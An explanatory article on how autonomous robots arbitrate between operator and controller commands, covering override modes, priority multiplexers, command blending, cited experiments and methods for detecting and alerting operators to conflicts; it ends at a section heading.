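# Operator Override of Autonomous Robots: Reporting Conflicting Commands and Returning Control

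## What it means to override an autonomous robot

An autonomous robot chooses some of its own actions, such as which way to drive around an obstacle or when to go back and recharge. Its autonomous controller makes these choices without step-by-step instruction. Most such robots also have an operator, a person entitled to command or supervise the robot, either from beside it or from another building. The operator and the controller can both send commands to the same wheels, legs or arm, so their commands can conflict. Designers must therefore decide which command the robot executes, how the operator learns of the conflict and how the operator regains control.

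Removing either the operator or the robot's controller would remove the problem, but there are good reasons to keep both. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) gives three for keeping the operator: algorithms cannot cope with situations outside their design, some decisions (such as military ones) must stay with a person, and someone has to be able to take over from the software. The controller is needed because operators get tired, get busy or lose contact with the robot. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes how, after the 2011 tsunami, workers in hazmat suits at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant drove robots for many hours with only brief training. The robots had some autonomous functions, but because these were not trusted, the plant used pure teleoperation,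 in which a person commands every movement from a distance.

### Four acts that go by one name

Two commands conflict when a robot cannot carry out both, even if nothing has broken. For example, an operator might be using a joystick to steer a robot remotely on an inspection round, towards a stained pipe joint that she wants to see up close. The battery falls below a preset level, and the controller turns the robot round to head for the charging dock. She pushes the stick forward, but the robot keeps turning. Commercial robots have the features involved in this example. Boston Dynamics' *release notes* for Spot, its four-legged robot, describe autonomous missions with recharging docks and a return-to-dock function.

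The operator can respond in four ways, which everyday speech tends to lump together as "overriding" the robot.

The operator can change the robot's goal, for example by telling it to inspect the joint before docking. The controller still chooses the route and drives, but to the new destination. Operators in Chiou and colleagues' experiments did this when they clicked a point on a map and let the robot find its way there.

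The operator can instead override the controller in the strict sense, which means preventing, opposing or altering what it is doing without first switching it off. While she holds the stick over, the robot goes her way, but the controller keeps running and computing a route to the dock. When she lets go, the robot turns for the dock again. In *Sharing but Not Caring*, Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025) report that users of their earlier telepresence robot (a camera on wheels that a remote person drives) disliked how it went back to its own path once their input stopped, and felt they were "fighting against the robot".

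Disengagement goes further and switches off the autonomous controller, so the robot stays where the operator leaves it. It will not go home by itself, and if she forgets about the battery, no software will respond when it runs low.

Aviation distinguishes overriding an autopilot from disengaging it. Garmin's *Control Wheel Steering (CWS)* (2026) describes a function that lets a pilot fly by hand while the autopilot stays engaged. The pilot holds a button down for five seconds to detach the autopilot's pitch and roll motors from the control surfaces, and the display shows "CW" in place of "AP" during the manoeuvre. The current US certification rule for autopilots, in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), covers the two acts in separate clauses. After a disengagement, every pilot must get a visual and an auditory warning. When the crew applies an override force, the autopilot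 may not create a potential hazard. Conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot contributed to a 1994 accident at Nagoya, Japan, according to EASA (2006), the European aviation regulator.

The same push on the controls can have different effects, depending on the design. *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016), guidance from the US regulator, the FAA, deals separately with overrides that disengage the autopilot and overrides that leave it engaged. Robot controls can be similarly ambiguous, and Kalliokoski and colleagues' 2025 experiments used one joystick in two ways. In one condition, the user overrode the robot's controller. The robot followed the joystick whenever the user gave input and the controller the rest of the time. In the other, the robot always followed its controller, and the user changed the plan by holding a trigger and pushing the joystick left or right. On release,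 the planning software gave preference to a strip on that side, which shifted the route towards it while still avoiding obstacles. Two studies with 20 participants each found no significant difference in workload between the conditions and no loss of efficiency from the second, though samples of that size could have missed a modest difference.

The fourth act is to stop the robot. A stop ends the motion, whoever commanded it, without deciding where the robot should go. Boston Dynamics' Spot has separate software for this, the *E-Stop Service*, which can cut power to the actuators immediately or have the robot first try to halt and sit down.

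### Who has control, and who may change that

How much of a fight the operator has on her hands depends on how the robot divides control in the first place.

Under traded control, one party at a time commands the robot. *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, written in 1997 by Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues at NASA's Johnson Space Center, gives the example of a space-station robot that fetches and stows a lamp. A person operates the gripper to grasp the lamp, and the robot does the rest by itself.

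Under shared control, both parties command it at once. The robot arm in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, for example, moves to a mixture of the position its user commands and the position its controller computes. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024) the mixture is a weighted average,

x = (1 − γ) · x_operator + γ · x_controller,

in which γ = 0 leaves everything to the person and γ = 1 everything to the controller. This is blending. The mixing can also take place in the hardware: *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes vehicles in which driver and controller each exert a force on the same control. A drawback, which Chiou and colleagues point out, is that under shared control the operator cannot directly switch mode and take over. All she notices is a robot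 that follows her less than she expected. The navigation method in *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) was the favourite of its test users, with 19 votes, and some of them still remarked that it sometimes took control and overrode their commands.

Under supervisory control, the robot works almost alone while the operator watches. She intervenes at the level of tasks, for example by removing one stop from an inspection robot's route or halting the robot.

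Researchers do not agree on these labels. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024) classifies supervisory control as shared control, whereas Chiou and colleagues reserve "shared" for the mixing of inputs. They also count safeguarded teleoperation, in which a person drives and the controller intervenes only to prevent collisions, as shared control. *Tele-Traversability* (2026) places it halfway between direct teleoperation and shared control because the system neither infers the operator's intent nor offers another path when it blocks her. For override, the label matters less than what the operator and the controller can do to each other. A safeguarding controller can block a command but cannot drive the robot to its dock on its own.

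In a mixed-initiative system, both the operator and the robot may change the mode, which is the current division of control (manual, supervised or autonomous, for example). A search robot might switch itself to autonomous driving when progress stalls, and its operator can switch it back with a button. The inspection robot must be of this type, since it changed from manual driving to its own return trip without the operator's consent. If only the operator had been able to change the mode, the robot could have flashed a warning, but it would have continued towards the pipe joint.

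Tessier and Dehais argue that if only the robot can change the mode, the operator cannot take over when she thinks it is behaving wrongly, while if only the operator can, performance suffers whenever she reacts slowly or makes a mistake. They think mixed initiative, in which either can change the mode, is the most promising option if designers tune it properly. However, they note that one scheme they review for passing decisions between operator and robot does not specify who has priority when the two disagree. This is a question of authority, which is the power to control a function of the robot to the exclusion of someone else.

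### Where conflicts come from

The inspection robot and its operator have different goals, but several other kinds of conflict look much the same to the operator. *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023) describes a typical sequence in industrial process control, in which a person and a machine observe different things, so they interpret the situation differently and therefore act differently. They can also observe the same things but interpret them differently, or share an interpretation and still act differently.

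Chiou and colleagues observed an unplanned conflict between operators' goals and those built into a robot's switching software. Twelve volunteers drove a wheeled robot through university offices set up as a disaster site, with stuffed animals as victims and printed hazard signs. The software was designed on the assumption that whoever was in control would stay fairly close to an expert planner's path to the middle of each room, and it could switch to autonomous driving when performance dropped. When some volunteers drove up to a sign to read it, the software detected a deviation from the goal and took over. The volunteers had not finished looking, so they took control back. The driving mode changed about 15 times per run on average, compared with about nine when only the operator could change it. Volunteers who lost control to the software more often also took longer, though Chiou and colleagues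 acknowledge that weaker drivers may simply have triggered it more. The same software had improved performance in an earlier simulated test, where the task gave operators little reason to leave the planned path.

Different information can have the same effect as conflicting goals. Kortenkamp and colleagues stress that under traded control, the robot lacks information about what changed while a person was in charge. The operator may have forgotten to secure a fastener, or may have put a tool down at a slightly different angle. In their example, the operator is supposed to close the robot's left gripper on a lamp but mistakenly closes the right one on a fire extinguisher. The software keeps waiting for a left-hand grasp. Unless it also checks the right arm afterwards, it will plan the next step as though the right gripper were empty.

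The operator may also be mistaken about the current mode, thinking that she is steering when the robot has gone back to driving itself, or the reverse. Aviation researchers call this mode confusion, and Tessier and Dehais mention crews who did not realise that the autopilot had disconnected. Under the US autopilot rule, the position of a selector switch does not count as an indication of mode, presumably because it shows what the crew asked for, which may differ from what the autopilot is doing.

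A fault can make the controller conflict with an operator who is plainly right. Wen cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a faulty sensor activated an automatic system that pushed the aircraft into a dive and prevented the pilot from pulling up. Similarly, a battery gauge stuck at a low reading would send the inspection robot home with a full battery. Wen also lists human error, cyberattack and sabotage as causes, so the machine need not be at fault.

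Lastly, a command can arrive late or not at all. Kalliokoski and colleagues built a one-second delay into their controls to imitate a slow network. Their robot cruised at one metre per second, so it travelled a metre before any correction took effect. In Chiou and colleagues' test, weak WiFi in one of the offices delayed both the commands to the robot and the picture from it. An operator may mistake the lack of response for a refusal and push harder.

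Which of the four acts will help depends on the cause. A new goal resolves a conflict of goals, but it may not help with a stuck gauge. In that case the operator has to override the gauge or disengage the controller. If the battery really is low, overriding the return trip may strand the robot farther from its dock. The operator often can't identify the cause from the robot's movements alone.

### Getting control back

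To regain control, the operator must know that there is a conflict, have an input that works, and be able to control the robot once she takes over.

Operators may not know about a failure even when their screens report it. When Tessier and Dehais staged a battery failure much like the one above, nine of 13 operators missed the alarms on their screens.

An operator's input can fail even when the joystick, the radio and the robot all work. Spot accepts commands from one owner at a time, and Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* describes how ownership passes. The owning program must keep sending signals to retain its lease. If the signals stop for long enough, the lease goes stale and another program may acquire it. If this happens while the operator's tablet is out of contact, the robot rejects her commands when the link returns, because her lease is older than the new owner's. She can take ownership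 by force, but the documentation reserves this step for a human who knows what they are taking control from.

A robot may also receive a command and not act on it. *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003) describes a robot that asked its driver questions when it met a problem, such as whether it could drive through a tight gap. The interface allowed nothing else while the driver answered, so the driver had to stop driving. One of the eight volunteers complained that the robot would "ask you again and again until you give in". The complaint stemmed from safeguards against damage, which could make the robot seem inflexible when someone drove it fast through clutter.

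As for the third condition, Chiou and colleagues designed their software on the assumption that whichever party receives control can correct the problem. They list the failure of this assumption among the causes of conflict, and it can fail for people as much as for software. An operator who takes over halfway through a doorway, with a delayed picture, may well steer worse than the controller did. Tessier and Dehais object that designers often treat the human as an "infallible resort".

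A stop button gives the operator a reliable way to stop the robot, but she still has to know that she should press it. Spot's stop service partly addresses this with a heartbeat. One or more designated programs must keep confirming that they can reach the robot, so a broken link can stop it even if nobody notices the break. Since version 3.3 of the software, customers have been able to run the robot without this service. The heartbeat detects a lost connection, so it doesn't help in the inspection case, where the connection is fine.

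The button also does not let the operator steer the robot. A legged robot cannot hold itself up without motor power, which is a reason to have it sit down first. According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, a program must acquire a lease to drive Spot and, once it has control, maintain the software stop. If the operator presses the button as the inspection robot starts back with a low battery, the robot stops somewhere between the pipe joint and the dock, and someone still has to drive it to one or the other.

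## How a robot chooses between competing commands

When the operator and the controller send different speed commands to the same wheels, software between them and the motors has to produce a single command from the two, using a rule that engineers call arbitration. Such a rule kept the inspection robot turning for its dock while its operator pushed the stick forward, even if nobody considered that case when writing it.

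### Switching and fixed priority

The simplest rule is a switch between two modes. In manual mode, the robot executes the operator's commands and discards the controller's, and in autonomous mode it does the reverse. The robot never combines the two, so an operator who knows the mode can predict whose commands it will follow. The rule doesn't specify who may change the mode.

Many robots rank their sources of commands instead of using a mode button. ROS (the Robot Operating System, a widely used open-source framework for robot software) does this with a program called twist_mux, named after the "twist" messages that carry a robot's forward and turning speeds. According to the ROS Wiki, each source has a priority from 0 to 255 and a timeout in seconds. Whenever a message arrives, the program ignores any source that has sent nothing for longer than its timeout, picks the highest priority among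 the rest and passes on that source's message unchanged. The wiki's example gives autonomous navigation a priority of 10, a keyboard 90, and a joystick and a tablet 100 each, although it advises against equal priorities. Each source in the example has a timeout of half a second, so the operator takes control by using the joystick, and control returns to autonomous navigation half a second after the joystick's last message.

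At least one robot maker, PAL Robotics, still documents the program on its *twist_mux* page. The ROS Wiki describes an older multiplexer, written for the Kobuki robot base, that also drops a source after a set timeout. Designers using this scheme don't have to give the operator the highest priority. *Parameters for cmd_vel_mux*, a question on a ROS help forum, quotes a configuration that gives a "safe reactive controller" priority 10 and the operator's keyboard only 7.

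The timeout matters most when the operator's messages stop arriving, which can happen over a poor radio link even while she is holding the stick. Suppose the joystick messages stop for 0.7 s. For the first 0.5 s, the joystick still counts as active, so twist_mux blocks the navigation commands. It also has no joystick messages to pass on, so the wheels' behavior depends on the motor controller. twist_mux then lets the navigation commands through for 0.2 s, until the next joystick message arrives. At 1.5 m/s, the robot travels 0.3 m in those 0.2 s, following navigation commands that the operator thinks she has overridden.

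The example in ROS Index's *twist mux controller*, a counterpart for the newer ROS 2, uses a 0.2 s timeout. With that setting, the same gap in the operator's commands would hand over control for 0.5 s, during which the robot would travel 0.75 m. A longer timeout tolerates longer gaps but delays the handover when the operator really has gone. A timeout of zero disables the check, so a joystick program that crashed could shut out the navigation software permanently.

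Locks can also cover the gap. In twist_mux, a lock is an on/off signal with its own priority, and it blocks sources with lower priorities. If the operator's console sets a lock at priority 100 before she starts driving, navigation commands stay blocked however long the gap lasts. Locks can have timeouts too, but with the opposite effect, since a lock engages if the program sending its signal stops.

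### Blending, voting and filtering

Blending executes a weighted average of the two commands:

u = (1 − a) · u_operator + a · u_robot

This is the formula used for the shared-control arm described earlier, with the executed command written as u and the controller's share as a instead of γ. Chiou and colleagues take it from Dragan and Srinivasa, who let the value of a vary with the situation.

Averaging works well when the two commands differ a little, for example when an operator's hand is unsteady and the controller is heading for the same place. It can fail badly when there are two good ways of doing something. Suppose a robot is driving towards a post. The operator steers left round it at 0.6 rad/s and the controller steers right round it at 0.6 rad/s. Counting left as positive and setting a = 0.5,

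u = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.

If an operator steers left around a post at 0.6 rad/s while the robot's own controller steers right at the same rate, blending the commands with equal weights cancels the turns. The robot drives straight into the post, although either command alone would have avoided it. Two pilots' inputs can cancel in the same way on an aircraft that adds them together. Unequal weights help only if they differ enough. If the controller's command has weight a and the operator's has weight 1 − a, the blended left turn is 0.6 × (1 − 2a) rad/s. With a = 0.3, the robot turns left at 0.24 rad/s, less than half the rate the operator asked for, and may still clip the post.

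Voting avoids the cancellation by choosing among whole actions. Fong and colleagues describe an architecture called DAMN, in which software modules, which can include teleoperation, vote on the possible actions. Suppose that at the post the operator's module gives 1 point to left, 0.5 to straight on and none to right, while an obstacle-avoidance module gives 1 to right, 0.6 to left and −1 to straight on. Left wins with 1.6 points against 1 for right and −0.5 for straight on, so the robot goes left, as the operator wanted. If a third module gives right another 0.8 points because the dock lies that way, right wins with 1.8 and the operator is outvoted.

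A safety filter edits or blocks a command just before the robot executes it, as in safeguarded teleoperation. Suppose the operator and the controller steer around a post in opposite directions, and the robot averages their commands. A filter that checked each command separately would pass both, since both are safe, but the average would send the robot into the post. Only a filter placed after the blending would catch this and cut the forward speed. Even then, the robot would stop in front of the post, with the two steering commands still cancelling out.

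Fong and colleagues instead had the robot ask its driver questions. Two of the eight volunteers learned to get it through doorways by driving it at them, waiting for it to ask about the tight gap, and answering yes. The other six never discovered this method and could not get the robot through tight passages. The approach depends on the operator being free to answer, and some volunteers left questions waiting for a long time while they were busy with difficult driving.

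### Blending with learned policies

Recent work has applied the blending formula to learned policies, neural networks trained on recorded demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three rules on an arm driven by a vision-language-action model, a policy that also takes a written instruction. It used tasks that the model usually failed by itself, such as stacking cups or taking a pen out of a cup. Fourteen people did tasks in simulation and 13 on a real arm, without knowing which rule was active.

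All three rules leave the policy in full control (a = 1) until the operator touches the gamepad. Under takeover, any input above a tiny threshold sets a to 0, which amounts to switching. The fixed blend sets it to 0.5. The third rule sets a according to how well the two commands agree,

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)),

where θ is the angle between them. If they point the same way, the policy gets 99.75% of the control, and if they point in opposite directions it gets 0.25%.

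| Rule | a while the operator steers | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | – | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Operator alone | 0 | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Takeover | 0 | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Fixed blend | 0.5 | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Agreement-based blend | 0.0025 to 0.9975 | 75.0% | 67.2% |

In simulation, the fixed blend did no better than unaided teleoperation, and people rated it as slightly more work. Zhou and colleagues think this is because one task needed a long movement directly against the policy. Equal and opposite commands cancel out in a blend, so the arm stays where it is. On the real arm, all three rules beat unaided teleoperation, and plain takeover had the highest success rate. The significance tests compared each rule only with teleoperation, so the order among the three is uncertain. Still, the results give little reason to prefer a fixed blend to a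 switch.

Some commands, such as opening or closing a gripper, cannot be averaged. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave the operator's gripper command priority with a timeout. On the real arm, the policy could not reverse that command for five seconds.

An agreement-based weight would get the robot round the post if the software compared only the turns, because they are exactly opposed and the operator would get nearly all the control. But comparing whole commands can hide the disagreement about steering. Suppose both parties also ask for the same forward speed, and that speed counts as 1 on the scale on which each turn counts as 0.6. The shared forward speed raises the cosine to 0.47, so the formula gives a = 0.94 and the robot turns right at 0.53 rad/s while the operator steers left.

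*BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculates the policy's share of control, a, separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, because people seldom control all of these at once. The separation would also limit the masking. The policy's share falls when the two commands diverge, when the policy is in a situation unlike its training data, or when the operator pushes harder. If the commands agree perfectly and the policy is fully confident, its target share is 0.96 when the operator's input is at a tenth of full strength, 0.25 at half strength and almost zero at full strength. The actual share moves halfway to the target at each time step, which gives the operator a chance to react to the change.

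Smith and colleagues use blending to teach the robot. People correct the policy as it works, and the corrected movements become new training data. On two real tasks, policies trained this way succeeded on their own at least 30 percentage points more often than policies trained on corrections made under full human control. Two of the researchers had collected that data. Data from 14 novices produced smaller gains, and blending did better in three of four conditions. The novices finished their corrections faster with blending, but the study found no difference in how they rated the experience. The main measure is how well the robot later works alone, so these results are only indirect evidence of whether an operator's command prevails during a conflict.

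*Assistron* (2026) deals with policies that have several distinct ways of doing a task. The policy may propose any one of them, and averaging that proposal with a conflicting command, known as linear blending, can make the assistance useless. *Assistron* instead combines the operator's command with the whole range of actions the policy might produce. For example, if the policy would accept going round a post on either side and the operator steers left, the robot could go left too. In a test on one task, putting a grape in a drawer, this method helped more consistently than linear blending.

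### Who may take control from whom

None of these rules settles who may change the rule or the mode while the robot is running. Tessier and Dehais distinguish three grades of authority that a person or a controller can have over a shared resource, such as the robot's drive. The lowest is access, which lets one party use the drive when it is free. Pre-emptability lets a party take the drive while the other is using it. A control guarantee prevents the other party from taking the drive away from whoever has it.

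These grades apply between pairs of parties, so an operator may be able to pre-empt the navigation software but not a colleague. Giving one party a higher grade also reduces the other's control. If the operator has a control guarantee, the controller cannot use the drive even when she leaves it idle. In the twist_mux example, the joystick can pre-empt the navigation software, which has only access, and a lock gives the joystick something close to a guarantee.

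When both parties have only access, each has to wait for the other to release control, but when both can pre-empt, they can take control from each other indefinitely. For example, the inspection robot's controller takes over whenever the battery is below the preset level and the robot is not heading for the dock. The operator takes over whenever the robot leaves the pipe joint before she has inspected it. When the controller turns the robot towards the dock, the robot leaves the joint, so the operator takes control back. The robot is then no longer heading for the dock, so the controller takes over again. This continues until the battery is empty, unless somebody changes a goal or gives up the right to pre-empt.

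Fixed priority prevents two command sources from pre-empting each other by allowing only one to do so, but the designer has to choose which one in advance, without knowing which will be right.

### Conflict for control in experiments

Chiou and colleagues let either party pre-empt the other. They built on an experiment reported in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework for controlling a remotely operating mobile robot* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016). Twenty-four people, 23 of whom produced usable data, drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one stretch, artificial noise in the laser scanner hampered the robot's navigation. In another, the driver had to judge whether pairs of drawings showed the same object rotated. Each person drove once by joystick, once by clicking destinations on a map and once with a button to switch between the two.

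The later work added software that could also switch modes. It compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed an idealised route planner recommended, and smoothed the shortfall so that each new reading made up 6% of the smoothed value. The first version switched modes whenever the smoothed shortfall passed 0.07 m/s. An idle robot with a shortfall of 0.1 m/s would pass that threshold after 20 consecutive readings. In pilot tests, this version switched far too often. The next version replaced the single threshold with graded categories such as "small" and "large". It also did not switch modes while the robot was reversing, since a driver who reverses is probably getting out of a tight spot.

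Sixteen of the original volunteers returned after seven months and drove the same simulated course. They took an average of 374 s when both they and the software could switch modes, against 419 s when only they had been able to and 392 s with only the software switching. Their scores on NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire on which lower is easier, were 33, 44 and 29 respectively. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may be due to practice, because everyone had driven the maze before. When both could switch modes, the software started only 1.3 of the 13.6 mode changes in an average run, and for four people it started none.

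In the physical experiment in the university offices, the software had more occasion to interfere because a box missing from the map narrowed a doorway and shiny surfaces disturbed the laser. Average times were 366 s with the joystick alone, 328 s when only the driver could switch, and 350 s when both the driver and the software could. Driver-only switching was significantly faster than the joystick alone, but shared switching did not differ significantly from either.

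Drivers who had gone up to a sign to read it found the software taking over, and they took control back. Chiou and colleagues call this a "conflict for control". In an average run, the software started only 3.4 of the mode changes and the drivers started the rest. The drivers also switched more often than when the software could not interfere, which fits the account of drivers undoing most of its changes. The software had to wait a couple of seconds after every mode change before it could switch again. This pause did not help, because a driver who needed longer to read a sign still met the condition for a takeover when the pause ended.

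*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* mentions a solution that Owan and colleagues devised for manufacturing in confined spaces, in which control transfers only if the party that did not propose the transfer consents. This prevents either party from pre-empting the other, but it could leave an operator unable to take over from a faulty controller that withholds consent.

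The hierarchical framework lets the driver and the software take control from each other, but it tries to reduce the software's mistaken takeovers. A webcam tracks the driver's head to estimate whether she is paying attention to the screen, and a second program infers from the robot's movements which place she is heading for. The software checks its rules in a fixed order and follows the first one that applies. If the driver is looking away while the robot moves under manual control, the software takes over. If she is paying attention and appears to be exploring a place of interest, the software leaves her in control even when progress is slow. The older rules about speed come after these.

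Thirteen people drove a simulated robot through a disaster site with the old switching software and with the new. The experimenters counted 9.9 conflicts per run with the old version and 4.8 with the new, and the drivers' own counts fell from 9.0 to 3.9. Mode changes fell from 28 to 16 per run and collisions from 1.2 to 0.2. (The paper gives p = 0.23 for the collisions, probably a misprint, since the test statistic corresponds to 0.023.) Neither completion time nor workload changed significantly. The test was in simulation, where the earlier software had also done well. Even with the new software, drivers still had nearly five conflicts in a run of about four and a half minutes.

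## Detecting a disagreement and telling the operator about it

An arbitration rule can choose which of two conflicting commands a robot executes without anyone learning of the conflict. To tell the operator that the controller's commands conflict with hers, the robot needs software that detects the disagreement and a way to report it that she will notice while busy with something else.

### Comparing commands

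The most direct method is to compare the operator's command with the controller's and raise an alert when they differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time. Suppose the inspection robot's operator pushes the stick straight ahead while the controller turns the robot towards its dock at 0.6 rad/s. If the software tolerates a difference of 0.3 rad/s and waits one second, the alert comes one second after she starts pushing, and brushing the stick for half a second triggers no alert.

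A longer wait before alerting the operator means fewer pointless alerts, but a robot moving at 1 m/s travels another metre in the wrong direction for every second of waiting. The wait also has to be longer than any delay in the link. With a one-second delay, like the one Kalliokoski and colleagues built into their controls, an operator who steers exactly as the controller does would still seem to disagree for a second at the start of each turn, because she has not seen the turn yet.

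A centred joystick may send a speed of zero, which is identical to a command to stand still. Software that cannot tell the two apart will report a conflict whenever the operator lets go of the stick and lets the robot drive.

Aviation guidance asks for this kind of comparison. According to the FAA, the display should give a timely indication when the autopilot deviates from something the pilot commanded directly, such as a target altitude, or programmed in advance, such as crossing a waypoint. The guidance also covers a pilot whose own commands conflict, for example one who selects a climb and then a target altitude below the aircraft. The display should point out the contradiction and show what the autopilot will do by default. A robot's operator can make the same mistake by sending it to a pipe joint inside an area that she closed off an hour earlier. Software that only compares her joystick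 with the controller would miss this, since both instructions are hers. (Two people can also contradict each other, which is why some airliners have a "dual input" warning for pilots who move their sticks at the same time.)

### Comparing goals

The operator and the controller can issue different commands even when they have the same goal, as when they steer around opposite sides of a post. They can also issue the same command when their goals differ. If one is heading for the pipe joint and the other for the dock, and the same corridor leads to both, each will command "straight ahead" until the corridor forks, so comparing commands won't reveal the conflict until then. Comparing goals could reveal it earlier.

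The controller's goal is already in its software. The operator's goal is there too if she clicked on a map, but if she is using a joystick, the software has to infer it from her movements. It can list the places she might be heading for and work out how well each explains what she does. Suppose the joint and the dock are equally likely at first, and she would make a certain stick movement three times as often on the way to the joint as on the way to the dock. After one such movement the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the joint, a probability of 75%. After two they are 9 to 1 (90%), and after three they are 27 to 1 (96%). Software that waits for 95% would report a mismatch at the third movement.

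This calculation treats each movement as new evidence. A program that sampled the stick ten times a second and counted every sample would pass 95% after 0.3 seconds of a single push, which is far too soon. The method also includes only the places on its list, so it could be wrong about a driver who goes up to a sign to read it. Some drivers did this in Chiou and colleagues' experiment.

Tessier and Dehais suggest that the designer model the expected course of the whole operation, including what the robot, the operator and the interface should be doing at each stage, and that the software look for combinations that do not fit the model. They give the example of a Petri net, a diagram of states and the steps allowed between them, in which a conflict can appear as a state with no allowed next step. In the inspection example, the software might look for a robot in return-to-dock mode whose operator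 has grabbed the stick several times in the last 20 seconds. That combination would reveal a conflict without the software having to guess the operator's destination.

### Reading the operator

The plainest physical sign that an operator disagrees is force. A pilot who pushes against an engaged autopilot shows that she disagrees, even if the push is too weak to disengage it, and so does someone who leans on a robot arm.

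Gaze and heart rate are less direct. Tessier and Dehais use them to detect attentional tunnelling, in which a person concentrates so hard on one task or display that she misses critical information elsewhere. Their software measures an operator's focus from the share of time she spends looking at the video, the number of screen areas she looks at and how often she switches between them. It combines this with a measure of stress based on her heart rate to produce a tunnelling score. They show the scores of two operators, one who never understood a conflict with the robot and one who did. Both scores rose to "high" while the operators were steering by hand, before the conflict started. The second operator's score returned to "low" about ten seconds after the conflict ended. A high score therefore showed that an operator was concentrating, but could not have shown that a conflict had begun.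 It could still help the software choose how to present an alert, since an operator staring at the video will probably miss a small icon.

Chanel, Roy and colleagues (2020) show in *Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction* that such measurements leave much uncertain. Eighteen engineering students each carried out four missions with a simulated firefighting robot, which switched at random between manual and autonomous control. A program used gaze, heart activity, keystrokes and mouse clicks to predict whether a mission would score high or low. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for the two categories, was 74%; guessing would give 50%. Predicting a score is also easier than identifying the moment when someone starts to disagree with a robot.

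Brain signals might show when an operator notices a robot's mistake. When a person recognises an error, the brain produces an electrical pattern called an error-related potential, which a cap of electrodes can pick up by electroencephalography (EEG). Oklahoma State University's *OSU research uses brain signals to improve robot decision-making* (2026) describes a system that Hemanth Manjunatha's group is developing for remotely operated robots, for uses such as dismantling nuclear sites. When the software detects the pattern, the robot can slow down, stop or return control to the operator. Manjunatha argues that this saves time because the brain reacts to an error before the hand can move to correct it. To avoid hours of setup, the group first trains a model on patterns that people share and then adjusts it to each user. Separate rules, written in a formal language called Signal Temporal Logic,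 limit what the robot may do regardless of the brain signal. The university's account gives no detection rates or trial results.

Earlier research suggests that detecting disagreement will be the hard part. *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* proposed that a supervisor's brain signals could stop a factory robot without a button press. It also warned that these signals are difficult to extract quickly, and that researchers often study them in controlled settings or with simulated tasks. DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues added muscle sensors so that the supervisor could also correct the robot deliberately with a gesture. According to MIT CSAIL, the 2020 version of their system monitored gestures continuously but classified brain signals only in a time window tied to a known event. When a robot drives continuously, no known event marks the moment an operator disagrees,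 so the software would have to search the whole recording.

In *Characterizing Expectation Mismatch in a Brain-Controlled Upper-Body Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, people controlled a robotic arm support by imagining that they were reaching or resting, and a mismatch occurred when the device did something other than what they had commanded. A decoder that had not been fitted to the individual user detected these mismatches with an average AUC of 0.77. Given one mismatch and one correct action, it would give the mismatch the higher mismatch score 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

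Even a perfect detector would show only that the operator thinks something is wrong, and she may be mistaken. A robot that handed over control at every such signal would do so even when the operator had not noticed that the battery was low.

A deliberate signal is less ambiguous. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026), users chose commands for a robot arm by imagining movements and could cancel a wrongly decoded command by looking away. Accuracy was 86% in live use, compared with 70% on recorded test data. The paper attributes the difference to both the cancelling and averaging over several readings, so the contribution of gaze alone is unclear.

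### Rare conflicts and false alarms

A detector that checks continuously has many chances to be wrong. Suppose a real conflict occurs once an hour and the software catches 95% of them. It checks once a second, and 0.5% of the checks made when there is no conflict produce an alert anyway. There are 3,600 checks in an hour, so the operator gets

3,600 × 0.005 = 18

false alarms an hour, against 0.95 real alerts. Only 0.95 out of 18.95 alerts, about 5%, are real. She gets a false alarm every three minutes or so, and could reasonably conclude that the alerts are not worth reading.

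Catching every conflict would raise the share of real alerts only from 5.0% to 5.3%. Reducing false alarms would help much more. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.026%, or one false alarm in every 3,800 checks.

*NeuroCommitSSM* (2026) describes software that combines brain, muscle and eye signals to decide when an assistive robot should act. When the user was resting, the software wrongly triggered an action in 0.75 of every 1,000 periods. At one check a second, that rate would produce 2.7 false alarms an hour, and about a quarter of the alerts in the example would be real. When some sensors failed, one of the comparison programs made almost 100 errors per 1,000 periods, which would be almost 360 an hour. These errors concern the user's readiness to act, and detecting conflicts could be easier or harder.

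A system that decodes commands accurately can still activate falsely far too often for continuous monitoring. *EEG-Driven AR-Robot System for Zero-Touch Grasping Manipulation* (2025) reports 93.1% accuracy in decoding commands from brain signals, but a false activation rate of 8.3%. Decoding a command also took 4.69 seconds on average, and an operator could press a button in less time.

The software can reduce false alarms by waiting for two positive checks in a row. If errors occur at random, false alarms in the example fall from 18 an hour to 0.09. The software would catch about 90% of conflicts that lasted for only two checks, and roughly nine alerts in ten would be real. The improvement would be smaller in practice because the causes of false alarms tend to persist. A loose electrode, or a shiny wall that distorts the laser scanner's readings, can cause several errors in a row.

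The acceptable rate also depends on what an alert does. An operator can ignore a false message in the corner of the screen, but a robot that stops at every alert would stop unnecessarily 18 times an hour.

### When the operator does not see the alert

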